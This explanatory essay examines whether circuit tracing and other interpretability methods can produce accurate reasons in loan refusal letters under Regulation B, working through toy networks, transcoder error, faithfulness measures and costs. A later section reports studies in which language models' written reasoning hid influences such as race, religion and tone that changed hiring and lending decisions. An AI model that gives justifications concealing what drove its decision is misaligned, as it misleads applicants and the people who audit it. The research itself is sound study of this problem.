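The imaginary applicant's score can come from a network that fits on one line. It uses four yes-or-no characteristics, each equal to 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't: heavy use of available credit (u), a short file (s), a delinquency (d) and recent inquiries (q). The network adds this amount to the log-odds of default:

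> 4 × ReLU(u + s − 1) + 3d + 2.5q

ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The quantity ReLU(u + s − 1) is a hidden unit, an intermediate result between the inputs and the output.

| Heavy use (u) | Short file (s) | u + s − 1 | Hidden unit | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
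| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The unit responds only when heavy use and a short file occur together. If a researcher sets its output to zero for the imaginary applicant, who has all four marks, the total falls from 9.5 to 5.5.

The hidden unit shows that the network penalised only the combination of the two facts, which no reason code for a single characteristic expresses. The code "Balances too high relative to credit limits" suggests that heavy use counts by itself, and Shapley's formula splits the 4 between the two facts.

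Instead of setting the unit to zero, researchers often patch in its value from another case, and the result depends on which case they choose. If they used the value from an approved applicant who also had heavy use and a short file, it would still be 1 and the score would not change. If they used the average among approved applicants, and a fifth of those had both traits, the value would be 0.2 and the patch would remove 3.2. Someone therefore has to choose a reference profile, as with Shapley values.

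A differently built network can give the same score to all 16 possible applicants:

> 4 × ReLU(u) − 4 × ReLU(u − s) + 3d + 2.5q

Its first hidden unit responds to heavy use on any file and adds 4. Its second responds to heavy use on a long file and subtracts the same 4. The imaginary applicant has a short file, so the second unit is at zero, and a list of active units would show heavy use as the only reason for the 4.

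To discover that the short file mattered, a researcher would have to examine the inactive unit. Setting it to zero would change nothing, because its value is already zero. Replacing that value with the one it takes for a heavy user with a long file would lower the log-odds by 4.

### Finding the features

Each hidden unit in the toy networks has one clear meaning, which is rare in large networks. Researchers have done most of their tracing in language models, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words). These models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Each MLP layer contains many neurons, which are hidden units like those above.

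Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the usual explanation: the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the neurons' activity as features. In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder converts the activity into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them at zero for any one token. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from the few that remain. A transcoder has the same two parts, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. Both follow the same basic recipe:

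> a = ReLU(E x)
> ŷ = D a
> Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × P(a)

- x is the activity that goes in, and a is the list of feature activations.
- E and D are the weights of the encoder and the decoder.
- y is the activity to reproduce, and ŷ is the attempt. For an autoencoder y is the same as x, and for a transcoder it is the layer's output.
- P(a) is a penalty for active features, and λ sets how much it counts. Some designs fix the number of active features instead.

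The approximation begins with the reconstruction, which is easier to read but usually less accurate when fewer features are active. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature found at one layer can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. This simplifies the circuits by merging repeated steps, but it may hide steps that the real model takes one at a time.

Training produces features without labels. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and they can easily get the label wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers below 100, where they could check features against all 10,000 possible pairs. From text examples alone, they had thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, but the check showed it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A lender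 could run a similar check by plotting a feature's activity against credit use and file length.

### Connecting the features

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features led to one particular output. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. They replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder.
2. They add error terms, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real layer's.
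3. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values for this text. They also freeze the factors that the model uses to rescale its activity.
4. They calculate how much each feature received from every earlier feature, token and error term. Each contribution is the activity of the source multiplied by the weight of its connection to the feature.
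5. They prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the output.

After the third step, each feature's input is exactly the sum of the contributions to it. In the first toy network, heavy use and the short file would each contribute 1 to the hidden unit, a fixed −1 would bring the total to 1, and the unit would add 4 to the log-odds.

The error terms guarantee that the altered model matches the original exactly, but only for the given input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. The error terms also have no incoming arrows, so if one of them contributes heavily to an answer, the graph doesn't show what caused that term.

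Frozen attention can hide the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph of a language model that chose between "approve" and "decline" might have the same gap. Researchers have since begun to trace attention patterns too, but many questions about them remain open.

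Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the graph's features and other nodes, but it also loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may still remain. Researchers then group related features by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed.

### Testing a trace by patching

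The graph describes the altered model, so it provides only hypotheses about how the original works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the companion to the methods paper, tested such hypotheses by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

In one test, researchers gave the model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

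The researchers next suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, recorded from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

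These tests show the direction of an effect better than its size. The researchers usually pushed features well below zero, to a negative multiple of their normal activity, and generally applied the change at whichever layers gave the largest effect. They also changed whole groups of features at once. This hardly matters in the Dallas example, where the test is whether the answer changes. But a lender has to rank its reasons, so it would need to know whether a feature added 4 to the log-odds or only 2.

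### How much of a real model the methods capture

Ameisen and colleagues also ran the transcoder without error terms to test how well it could replace the MLP layers. They used an 18-layer research model and, to exclude easy cases, chose passages where the model had predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest transcoder, the model's top prediction stayed the same half the time.

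Newer transcoders still leave a good deal unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcoder that is limited to 360 active features per token but can use more of them in the layers that need them. On Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the transcoder left 27.1% of the variation in the MLP layers' output unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a version of the 2025 design that used 452 active features. Its attribution graphs were also more complete.

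| Model | Features in the transcoder | Average active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Ameisen and colleagues) | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (Zhuo and colleagues) | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

The rows are not evidence of a decline since 2025, because the models differ and Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder had far fewer features. The error also varies widely between layers, which the average does not show. When every layer of the Qwen model had the same feature budget, the error rose above 40% in some of the middle layers. Moving features from the last layers to those layers lowered the error by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

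Small errors at each layer add up on the way to an answer. In one graph they chose as representative, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the text, and the rest started at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they could trace 37% back to the words of the same text.

The graphs carry information about the underlying model. When Ameisen and colleagues switched features off, the effects they measured had a correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' ranking of how strongly features influenced one another. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later, but much less accurate many layers later.

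Lindsey and colleagues gave the best-known summary of the method's success, an informal estimate that their graphs provided "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they had tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and even in the successful cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did. A lender has to explain every refusal, including those where the method gives no satisfying insight.

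Some researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons, which eliminates the reconstruction error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" or "are" after "The parents". When they kept about 200 neurons working normally and set all the others to their average values, the model's preference for the correct verb was almost unchanged. Setting only those 200 to their average values almost eliminated the preference.

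Arora and colleagues made circuits of neurons about 100 times smaller than in previous attempts by measuring the neurons' activity inside the MLP layer instead of the layer's mixed output. They also used a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, which takes a single backward pass (a run of the model's calculation in reverse). They found neurons for the Dallas-to-Texas step as well, and could change the answer by adjusting them.

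This result is the most encouraging for lenders because it requires no second network that might misdescribe the first. But the sentences in the verb test followed four simple templates, and the scores were averages over many sentences, whereas an adverse action notice has to be right about one applicant. Someone must still label the neurons, and the neurons that matter may respond to unrelated things in other contexts.

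### Different traces of the same model

Two research teams could competently trace the same network and reach different explanations of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search completely. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to detect whether exactly one of two binary inputs was 1.

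Researchers searched a tiny neural network for every circuit, meaning a part of the network that could do its task alone, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps, such as "both inputs are 1" or "at least one input is 1". On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit's activity, so the network had more than 45,000 candidate explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

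The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, apparently because the network had less spare capacity. If these results hold more widely, it may be especially hard to identify a single explanation for a large credit network that produces only one score.

The test was lenient, since a circuit passed if it gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Some of those 85 circuits may have contributed little in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which should eliminate many candidates. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough.

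Some of the variety may also be superficial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that methods for locating circuits can return different sets of components that carry out the same computation. Likewise, the two toy credit networks have different units, but a full account of either would mention both the heavy use and the short file. A lender would have a problem mainly if equally well-supported accounts led to different letters.

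The features also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random numbers that set their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder weights closely matched those of a counterpart in the other autoencoder. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small research model, and only 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each had about 131,000 features.

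Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One run might therefore produce a feature for new borrowers close to their limits, while another might miss it or split it into several narrower features.

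Results were also more consistent with older autoencoders that penalise active features than with those that fix the number of active features. Zhuo and colleagues' more accurate transcoder uses the fixed-number approach. Paulo and Belrose did not test transcoders of that kind, so it is unclear whether the gain in accuracy reduced consistency.

The circuit that researchers find can also depend on the examples they use. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and in earlier work, paraphrasing the prompts was enough to change the circuit markedly. If a language model assessed loan files, two files that stated the same facts in different words might appear to have gone through different circuits.

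*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) links this instability to the level of detail. Circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP layers, were consistent for a given task but shared most of their components across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks but were also inconsistent within the same task. A lender using large-component circuits would give much the same explanation for every refusal, while one using neuron-level circuits might give similar applicants unrelated explanations.

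### What researchers have traced in credit models

No published study appears to have traced the circuits of a neural network trained on loan applications or bank transactions, or of a language model deciding whether to lend. The evidence that circuit tracing could support an adverse action notice therefore comes from other tasks, such as geography and grammar.

The closest research on tables of data concerns TabPFN, which has the same general architecture as a language model but was trained on artificial tables. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes, it can predict the outcomes of new cases without further training, so a lender could in principle give it a table of past borrowers. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes itself as the first mechanistic study of the model. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (June 2026) examined which of TabPFN's attention components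 cause particular calculations, and reported that no comparable causal analysis existed for models of tabular data.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) calls the early studies of TabPFN preliminary. It also distinguishes probing from patching, which a lender could easily confuse. A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's internal activity, while patching tests whether the network uses that quantity. A probe might predict an applicant's age from a credit network's activity even if age had no effect on the score, so a successful probe alone would be poor grounds for citing age in a letter or for accusing the lender of using it.

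Interpretability methods developed for one kind of data may not work on another. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) argues that methods developed for images fail on tabular data. It is an open question whether methods developed for text will do better on credit records.

Research on language models in finance has studied tasks related to lending, but not lending decisions themselves. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) used sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma models and labelled one feature as the seriousness, credit or financial risk associated with an entity. The feature might help show how such a model processes a loan file, but the experiments did not involve lending decisions. A survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mentions a study of how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, identifies possible violations of fair lending law. That model did not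 assess applicants.

An ordinary credit network should be easier to trace than a language model in some ways. It usually takes one row of figures and has no attention layers, so researchers don't have to freeze attention patterns to trace it. It may also be small. The network in the Wells Fargo demonstration used only ten characteristics, few enough that researchers could examine every hidden unit and vary the inputs systematically.

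But if the units had mixed meanings, the lender would need an autoencoder or transcoder, and it might lack the data to train one. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens for their 18-layer model, while the Wells Fargo researchers had 50,000 simulated customers. A small network would need far fewer features, but nobody has established how many loan applications would be enough to train the tool.

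A language model that decided loans would pose the opposite problem. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that many studies explain the choice of a single next token, while models in real use produce long passages. If a model wrote a page of analysis before declining an application, the graph for the word "decline" might lead back to that analysis, which researchers would then have to trace token by token as well.

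Orgad and colleagues also note that most methods require access to the model's weights. A lender that rents a proprietary model would have to rely on the developer to do the tracing. They criticise the form of many findings as well, since telling someone that two layers interact doesn't help them make a decision. Such a statement would be equally unhelpful in a refusal letter.

### What it would cost to trace every refusal

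Scorecard reasons cost almost nothing to produce. To estimate the cost of attribution graphs, suppose a lender uses a language model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), refuses 100,000 applications a year, and has application files of about 500 tokens each.

The lender would first need a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for a model of this size would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, training would cost about $11,500. The lender would probably have to pay this again whenever it retrained the model.

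Each refusal would then need its own graph. With about 100 active features per token, a file of 500 tokens has 50,000 active features, and a full graph requires one backward pass for each. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, a pass takes about 9 trillion operations. The whole graph takes about 450 quadrillion, which would run in about 15 minutes on the same chip. This is probably an overestimate, because researchers can calculate the most influential parts first and stop early.

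The largest cost is the time people spend reading the graphs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. The table uses three hours per refusal at $100 an hour, which is a low estimate because a loan file is longer than that.

| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the transcoder | 3,844 chip-hours | $11,500 |
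| Calculate 100,000 graphs | 25,000 chip-hours | $75,000 |
| Interpret 100,000 graphs | 300,000 staff hours | $30 million |

That is about $300 per refusal, and the work would occupy roughly 170 people full time. If only a quarter of the graphs gave a satisfying explanation, each of those explanations would cost about $1,200. Few lenders would pay that to explain a credit card refusal.

The estimate of human effort dates from March 2025, and automation may already have made it far too high. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that traces a model, groups the parts of the graph and describes them without human help. Its developers ran it on a whole set of questions about state capitals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models to do the labelling. If a model could interpret a graph for $1, the bill for 100,000 refusals would fall from $30 million to $100,000. The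 lender would still have to test whether the descriptions were right, and would still have no good explanation for refusals where the graph was uninformative.

A lender with a small credit network could avoid most of this expense by tracing the network once instead of tracing every refusal. Researchers would identify the important hidden units, test them by patching on many applicants, and agree on a phrase to describe each one. The network already calculates the units' values when it scores an applicant, so recording them would take almost no extra computation. This would work only if each unit meant the same thing for every applicant and the lender repeated the tests after retraining. In the first toy network, the software would only have to check whether the hidden unit was at 1 and, if so, consider "heavy credit use on a short file" as a reason.

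## When a stated reason is faithful to the model

Suppose a lender's software prints "heavy credit use on a short file" whenever a certain hidden unit in its model equals 1. The phrase is lawful only if it is accurate, but Regulation B does not explain what makes a statement about a model accurate. Researchers also disagree about what makes an explanation faithful.

### Predicting the score or describing the computation

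Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may rely on it, which could be worse than having no explanation. They also argue that people's ratings of explanations can't measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell true explanations from false ones would already understand the model.

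*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two common readings of faithfulness, behavioural and explanatory. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the model's internal activity, layer by layer, over some range of data. A table listing all 16 possible applicants to the toy credit networks, with their scores, would be perfectly behaviourally faithful but would not show how either network calculates those scores.

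Jacovi and Goldberg found that much research assumes two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They did not endorse the assumption, and the toy networks are a counterexample. As before, u stands for heavy credit use, s for a short file, d for a late payment and q for recent inquiries:

> Joint network: 4 × ReLU(u + s − 1) + 3d + 2.5q
> Cancelling network: 4u − 4 × ReLU(u − s) + 3d + 2.5q

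The joint network penalises only the combination of heavy use and a short file. The cancelling network penalises heavy use on every file, then removes the penalty if the file is long. Their scores are identical for every yes-or-no input.

The two networks would differ if the lender started to enter fractions. For an applicant halfway along both scales, with u and s at 0.5, the joint network adds nothing and the cancelling network adds 2. Someone who knew the formulas could predict this without testing it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs.

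Sharkey and colleagues also point out that attribution methods began as attempts to explain why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic research aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems. An adverse action notice has to explain a particular decision, so a lender that had traced its network's mechanism would still have to work out which parts of it mattered for the applicant in question.

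The explanatory reading also assumes that there is one computation to describe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is, but Méloux and colleagues give reason for doubt. They took two different algorithms for their tiny network's task and looked for places where the network might be carrying them out. They tested each placement by changing internal values and checking that the network responded as the algorithm predicted. Between them, the two algorithms passed perfectly in 159 different placements. They suggest that this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control the network. It would matter if the law required the one true account of what happened inside.

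### Three choices behind every measure

Even researchers who test only a model's outputs can disagree about whether an explanation is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues trace these disagreements to three choices and write them as a formula:

> Faithfulness = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], for comparisons ω drawn from ν

- ν (nu) determines which altered applications to compare with the real one.
- ℓ determines what counts as agreement between the explanation and the change in the model's score.
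- 𝒜 determines how to combine the results, for example by averaging them.

They rewrote eight existing measures in this form. One of these, comprehensiveness, removes the facts that an explanation names and rewards a large fall in the score. Another, sufficiency, keeps only the named facts and rewards a score that stays high. Both sound like reasonable tests of a refusal letter, but they can rank the same two letters in opposite orders. The imaginary applicant has all four marks and a total of 9.5:

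| Reasons in the letter | Fall in log-odds after removing the named facts | Log-odds added by the named facts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment; inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payment; heavy credit use | 7 | 3 |

The letter that cites heavy use scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing heavy use also removes the joint penalty of 4. But the letter that cites inquiries scores higher on sufficiency, because heavy use adds no penalty unless the file is also short.

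Shanklin and colleagues prove that the problem extends to a third measure, infidelity, which compares the numbers in an attribution with the changes in the model's score. In their example, a model gives a score of 20 to a case with four features, and removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution with those numbers has an infidelity of zero. But its top two features alone produce a score of 1, while the second and third alone produce 7. Removing the top two lowers the score by 14, while removing the third and fourth lowers it by 19. A different explanation therefore scores best on each measure.

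Shanklin and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct quantity for these measures to estimate. An explanation such as "late payment; heavy credit use" could mean that the score depended on these facts, or that these facts were enough to produce it. Someone has to choose which meaning is intended before anyone can test the explanation, and Shanklin and colleagues think the choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

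Credit law settles some of this:

| Choice | Settled by Regulation B and its comments | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to make | A lender may compare the applicant with the average near the cutoff or the average of all applicants. | Which average to use, and which facts to change together |
| What counts as agreement | The model must have scored every factor in the letter, and the letter must include every principal reason. | Whether a principal reason is one with a large share of the difference or one whose correction would help most |
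| How to combine results | The letter must be accurate for this applicant. | How to weigh several comparisons that involve the same applicant |

The CFPB's comments do not require a lender to describe how a factor counted, so an ordinary notice contains no numerical claim. A lender that failed the infidelity test could still have picked the right reasons, as long as its wrong numbers ranked the factors correctly. But being right on average is not enough, because a method that picks the right reasons for 95% of refused applicants still leaves the other 5% with inaccurate letters.

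Shanklin and colleagues' framework stays within the behavioural reading, since it uses only the model's scores. They acknowledge that a rival view could require the model's internal computation to use the factors the explanation cites.

### Must the two lenders send different letters?

Suppose one lender uses the joint network and another uses the cancelling network, and both refuse the imaginary applicant. The comments require each lender's reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

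The word "actually" supports different letters for the two networks, because it seems to refer to what this lender's system did, regardless of what another system with the same scores might have done. The joint network never penalises heavy use by itself, so "heavy credit use" poorly describes what it did. The cancelling network has a separate penalty for heavy use, which it applied to the applicant.

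Appendix C of Regulation B gives this side some support. A creditor that treats bank references and other kinds of reference as "distinct factors" should list them separately in a notice, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. By analogy, a lender whose network handles heavy use separately should disclose it separately.

If hidden units counted as factors, the two lenders could have different principal reasons. Suppose that approved applicants have no late payments or recent inquiries, and that half of them use their credit heavily but have long files. For each unit, each lender subtracts the average for approved applicants from the applicant's figure, as comment 5 allows lenders to do with the factors in a scorecard.

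| Contribution to the log-odds | This applicant | Approved average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint network: heavy use on a short file | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cancelling network: heavy use | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cancelling network: relief for a long file | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Both networks: late payment | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both networks: inquiries | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

If each lender could give only two reasons, the one with the joint network would give heavy use on a short file and the late payment. The one with the cancelling network would give the late payment and the inquiries.

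One argument for allowing identical letters is that both networks scored the same four facts. One network added a penalty and then cancelled it, while the other responded only when both facts were present, but a lender need not describe how the facts counted. Comment 5 also allows any method of choosing reasons whose results are similar enough to those of its examples, so whether a method is acceptable depends on its results. Any change or correction the applicant could make would affect both lenders' scores in the same way.

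Appendix C is weak support for sending different letters for the toy networks, because the distinction it draws changes the outcome for some applicants, while the difference between the networks never does. For example, a creditor that ignores references from finance companies will refuse some people whom a creditor that counts those references would accept.

Treating every internal step as a factor would also produce absurd results. One unit of a network could add 10 to the log-odds for a red car and another could subtract 10. The car's colour would never change anyone's score, but it would be the largest item in the calculation. A lender could also choose among equivalent networks to get the reasons it preferred. For instance, a third network could penalise every short file, then cancel that penalty for applicants with light credit use.

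The two lenders probably do not need to send different letters as long as their inputs are yes or no. Either could accurately cite heavy credit use and a short file together. If they switched to fractions, their scores would differ for some applicants, and the reasons they had to give might differ too.

### When the network infers a protected trait

A harder case arises when a network infers something about an applicant that the lender never entered. For example, a network might receive an applicant's postcode area, whether they send money abroad, and whether they shop at certain grocery stores. One hidden unit activates only when all three match a pattern common in one ethnic group, and it adds 4 to the log-odds. The applicant also has a late payment, which adds 3, and inquiries, which add 2.5.

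Shapley's formula divides the 4 equally among the three facts, so each gets about 1.3. A letter with two reasons would cite the late payment and the inquiries. Even a list of all five inputs would not mention ethnicity, although an account of the hidden unit might.

The inferred trait seems to be a factor that the lender scored. The network computed a quantity that tracked ethnicity, and this quantity raised the applicant's risk score. Comment 4 refers to factors "actually scored in the system", apparently whether or not anyone at the lender knew about them. The duty exists partly to deter discrimination, and it would deter little if a lender could avoid disclosing its use of a trait by having its model infer it.

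One can reply that the network scored only three facts, and that "ethnicity" is a researcher's name for a pattern among them. The label "recent migrant" might fit the same unit equally well. The unit might also switch on for someone outside the ethnic group, and a letter giving ethnicity as the reason would then puzzle that applicant.

Much depends on the strength of the evidence for the label. Changing the three facts together would reveal the effect of 4 without tracing. Researchers would need data on people whose ethnicity is known to connect that effect to ethnicity, whether they worked from inside or outside the network. Tracing could add evidence that the unit responds to other signs of ethnicity, such as surnames. If the unit did respond to them, ethnicity would describe it better than a list of the three original facts.

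*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports evidence of this kind from language models that screened job candidates. The researchers used 111 real IT résumés and varied the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. These instructions worked in simple prompts. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

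In another test, they removed the names and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, to suggest that a candidate was Black, and Georgetown and Emory to suggest that a candidate was White. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The models could have been responding to something else about the colleges, such as prestige.

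The researchers then edited the models' internal activity. Using a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, they found the average difference in activity between texts about Black and White people, which gave them a direction for race. They found a direction for gender the same way. While a model read a résumé, they set its activity along both directions to the midpoint between the groups, at every layer and token. This reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also worked in the college test, even though the directions came from explicit signals of race and not from information about colleges, which is good evidence that the models had inferred race and used it.

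The edits modestly lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points depending on the model. The edits show a tendency across many résumés but do not establish that race decided the outcome for any particular one. A lender could get better evidence about a single decision by running the refused application with and without the edit, but it would still have to check that the edit had changed nothing else that mattered.

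If a lender established that its model had refused someone for their inferred ethnicity, a more candid letter would hardly solve the problem, because Regulation B prohibits the discrimination whether or not the lender discloses it. Now that the regulation no longer includes the effects test, a lender that never looked inside its network might argue that it had not intended to treat anyone differently. A lender that found the unit inferring ethnicity and kept using the model would have a much weaker argument, which unfortunately gives lenders a reason not to look.

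BankersOnline's *credit scoring systems under reg b*, a trade guide, explains that a judgmental system may not score age. A general-purpose language model would probably count as a judgmental system, and it could easily infer someone's age from the year they finished school. If an inferred age counts as scored, a lender using such a model could break this rule without entering a date of birth.

### Reasons that a language model writes about itself

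A language model can write out its reasoning before it decides, and a lender might copy the main points into the letter. Karvonen and Marks checked whether such reasoning revealed the bias they had measured. They searched the justifications from three commercial models for keywords and also had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

The researchers also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the researchers changed only the demographic signal, but its written reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

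These results do not show that tracing would have succeeded where the written reasoning failed. Karvonen and Marks edited only open models, because they needed access to the internals, while the written reasoning they searched came from commercial models. They had also found the bias in both groups of models by changing the résumés and comparing decisions.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in lending. They tested seven models on 2,500 artificial loan applications, as well as on hiring and university admissions. One language model proposed details that might affect the decision, and others wrote versions of each application with and without them. The researchers reported a detail as a hidden influence if it significantly changed approval rates and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

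Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In two applications that differed only in that sentence, it treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by their creditworthiness in the other.

A refusal letter based on that reasoning would have cited the debt-to-income ratio. The ratio was in the file, and a loan officer would have found it a sensible reason. But the model had approved an application with the same ratio when the sentence about religion was different, so the letter would have left out something the decision depended on.

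Some other influences were less obviously improper. Two of the models approved applications written in a formal tone up to 4.4 percentage points more often, but usually did not cite the tone. If tone were a principal reason for a decision, the lender would be legally required to state it, even if it looked odd in a letter.

The figures are somewhat uncertain because a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended detail. The researchers' automatic check for such problems removed 42% of the proposed details but probably missed some. Their tool for detecting whether a model had cited a detail agreed with human judges 84% of the time, and most of its errors would have led the researchers to miss an influence rather than report a false one. The effects were small on average, so most refusals probably had nothing to do with religion or tone. But a lender could not identify the exceptions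 from the written reasoning, and would have to rerun each refused application with the relevant detail changed.

Training a model to reason does not seem to fix this. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with a related model without the same training. On loan applications, they found the same number of hidden influences in both.

Another common test uses a hint. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, researchers choose questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint towards a wrong answer. Among the cases where the model switches to that answer, they count how often its reasoning cites the hint as an influence. A lender could run this test by adding a note that "the branch manager has doubts" to files the model had approved. If 100 decisions changed to refusals and the model's reasoning cited the note as an influence in 30 of them, the score would be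 30%.

The score applies only to the kind of hint tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that results depend on how researchers deliver the cue. More generally, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. A good score on planted hints would therefore be weak evidence that a model's reasons for refusing loans are accurate.

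Written reasoning may be more reliable for some parts of a decision than for others. Karvonen and Marks suggest that it describes a model's process better when the task requires working through steps. For example, a model might need its written arithmetic to calculate an applicant's monthly payments. Deciding whether those payments are too high is more like screening a résumé, where a model can easily write a plausible justification for either answer.

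Under the comment on judgmental systems, a model's own account of its decision has no special status. Even if a court treated the model as the "person making the decision", the stated reasons would have to come from the factors the model reviewed, and its written reasoning would be only one piece of evidence of what those factors were.

### Must an accurate reason be mechanistic?

If outputs cannot reveal what a network computed, and a model's own account can't be trusted, it is tempting to conclude that only a mechanistic explanation can satisfy the law. The argument has four premises:

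1. A stated reason must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
2. In a neural network, those factors are steps in the internal computation.
3. Scores alone cannot establish which steps took place.
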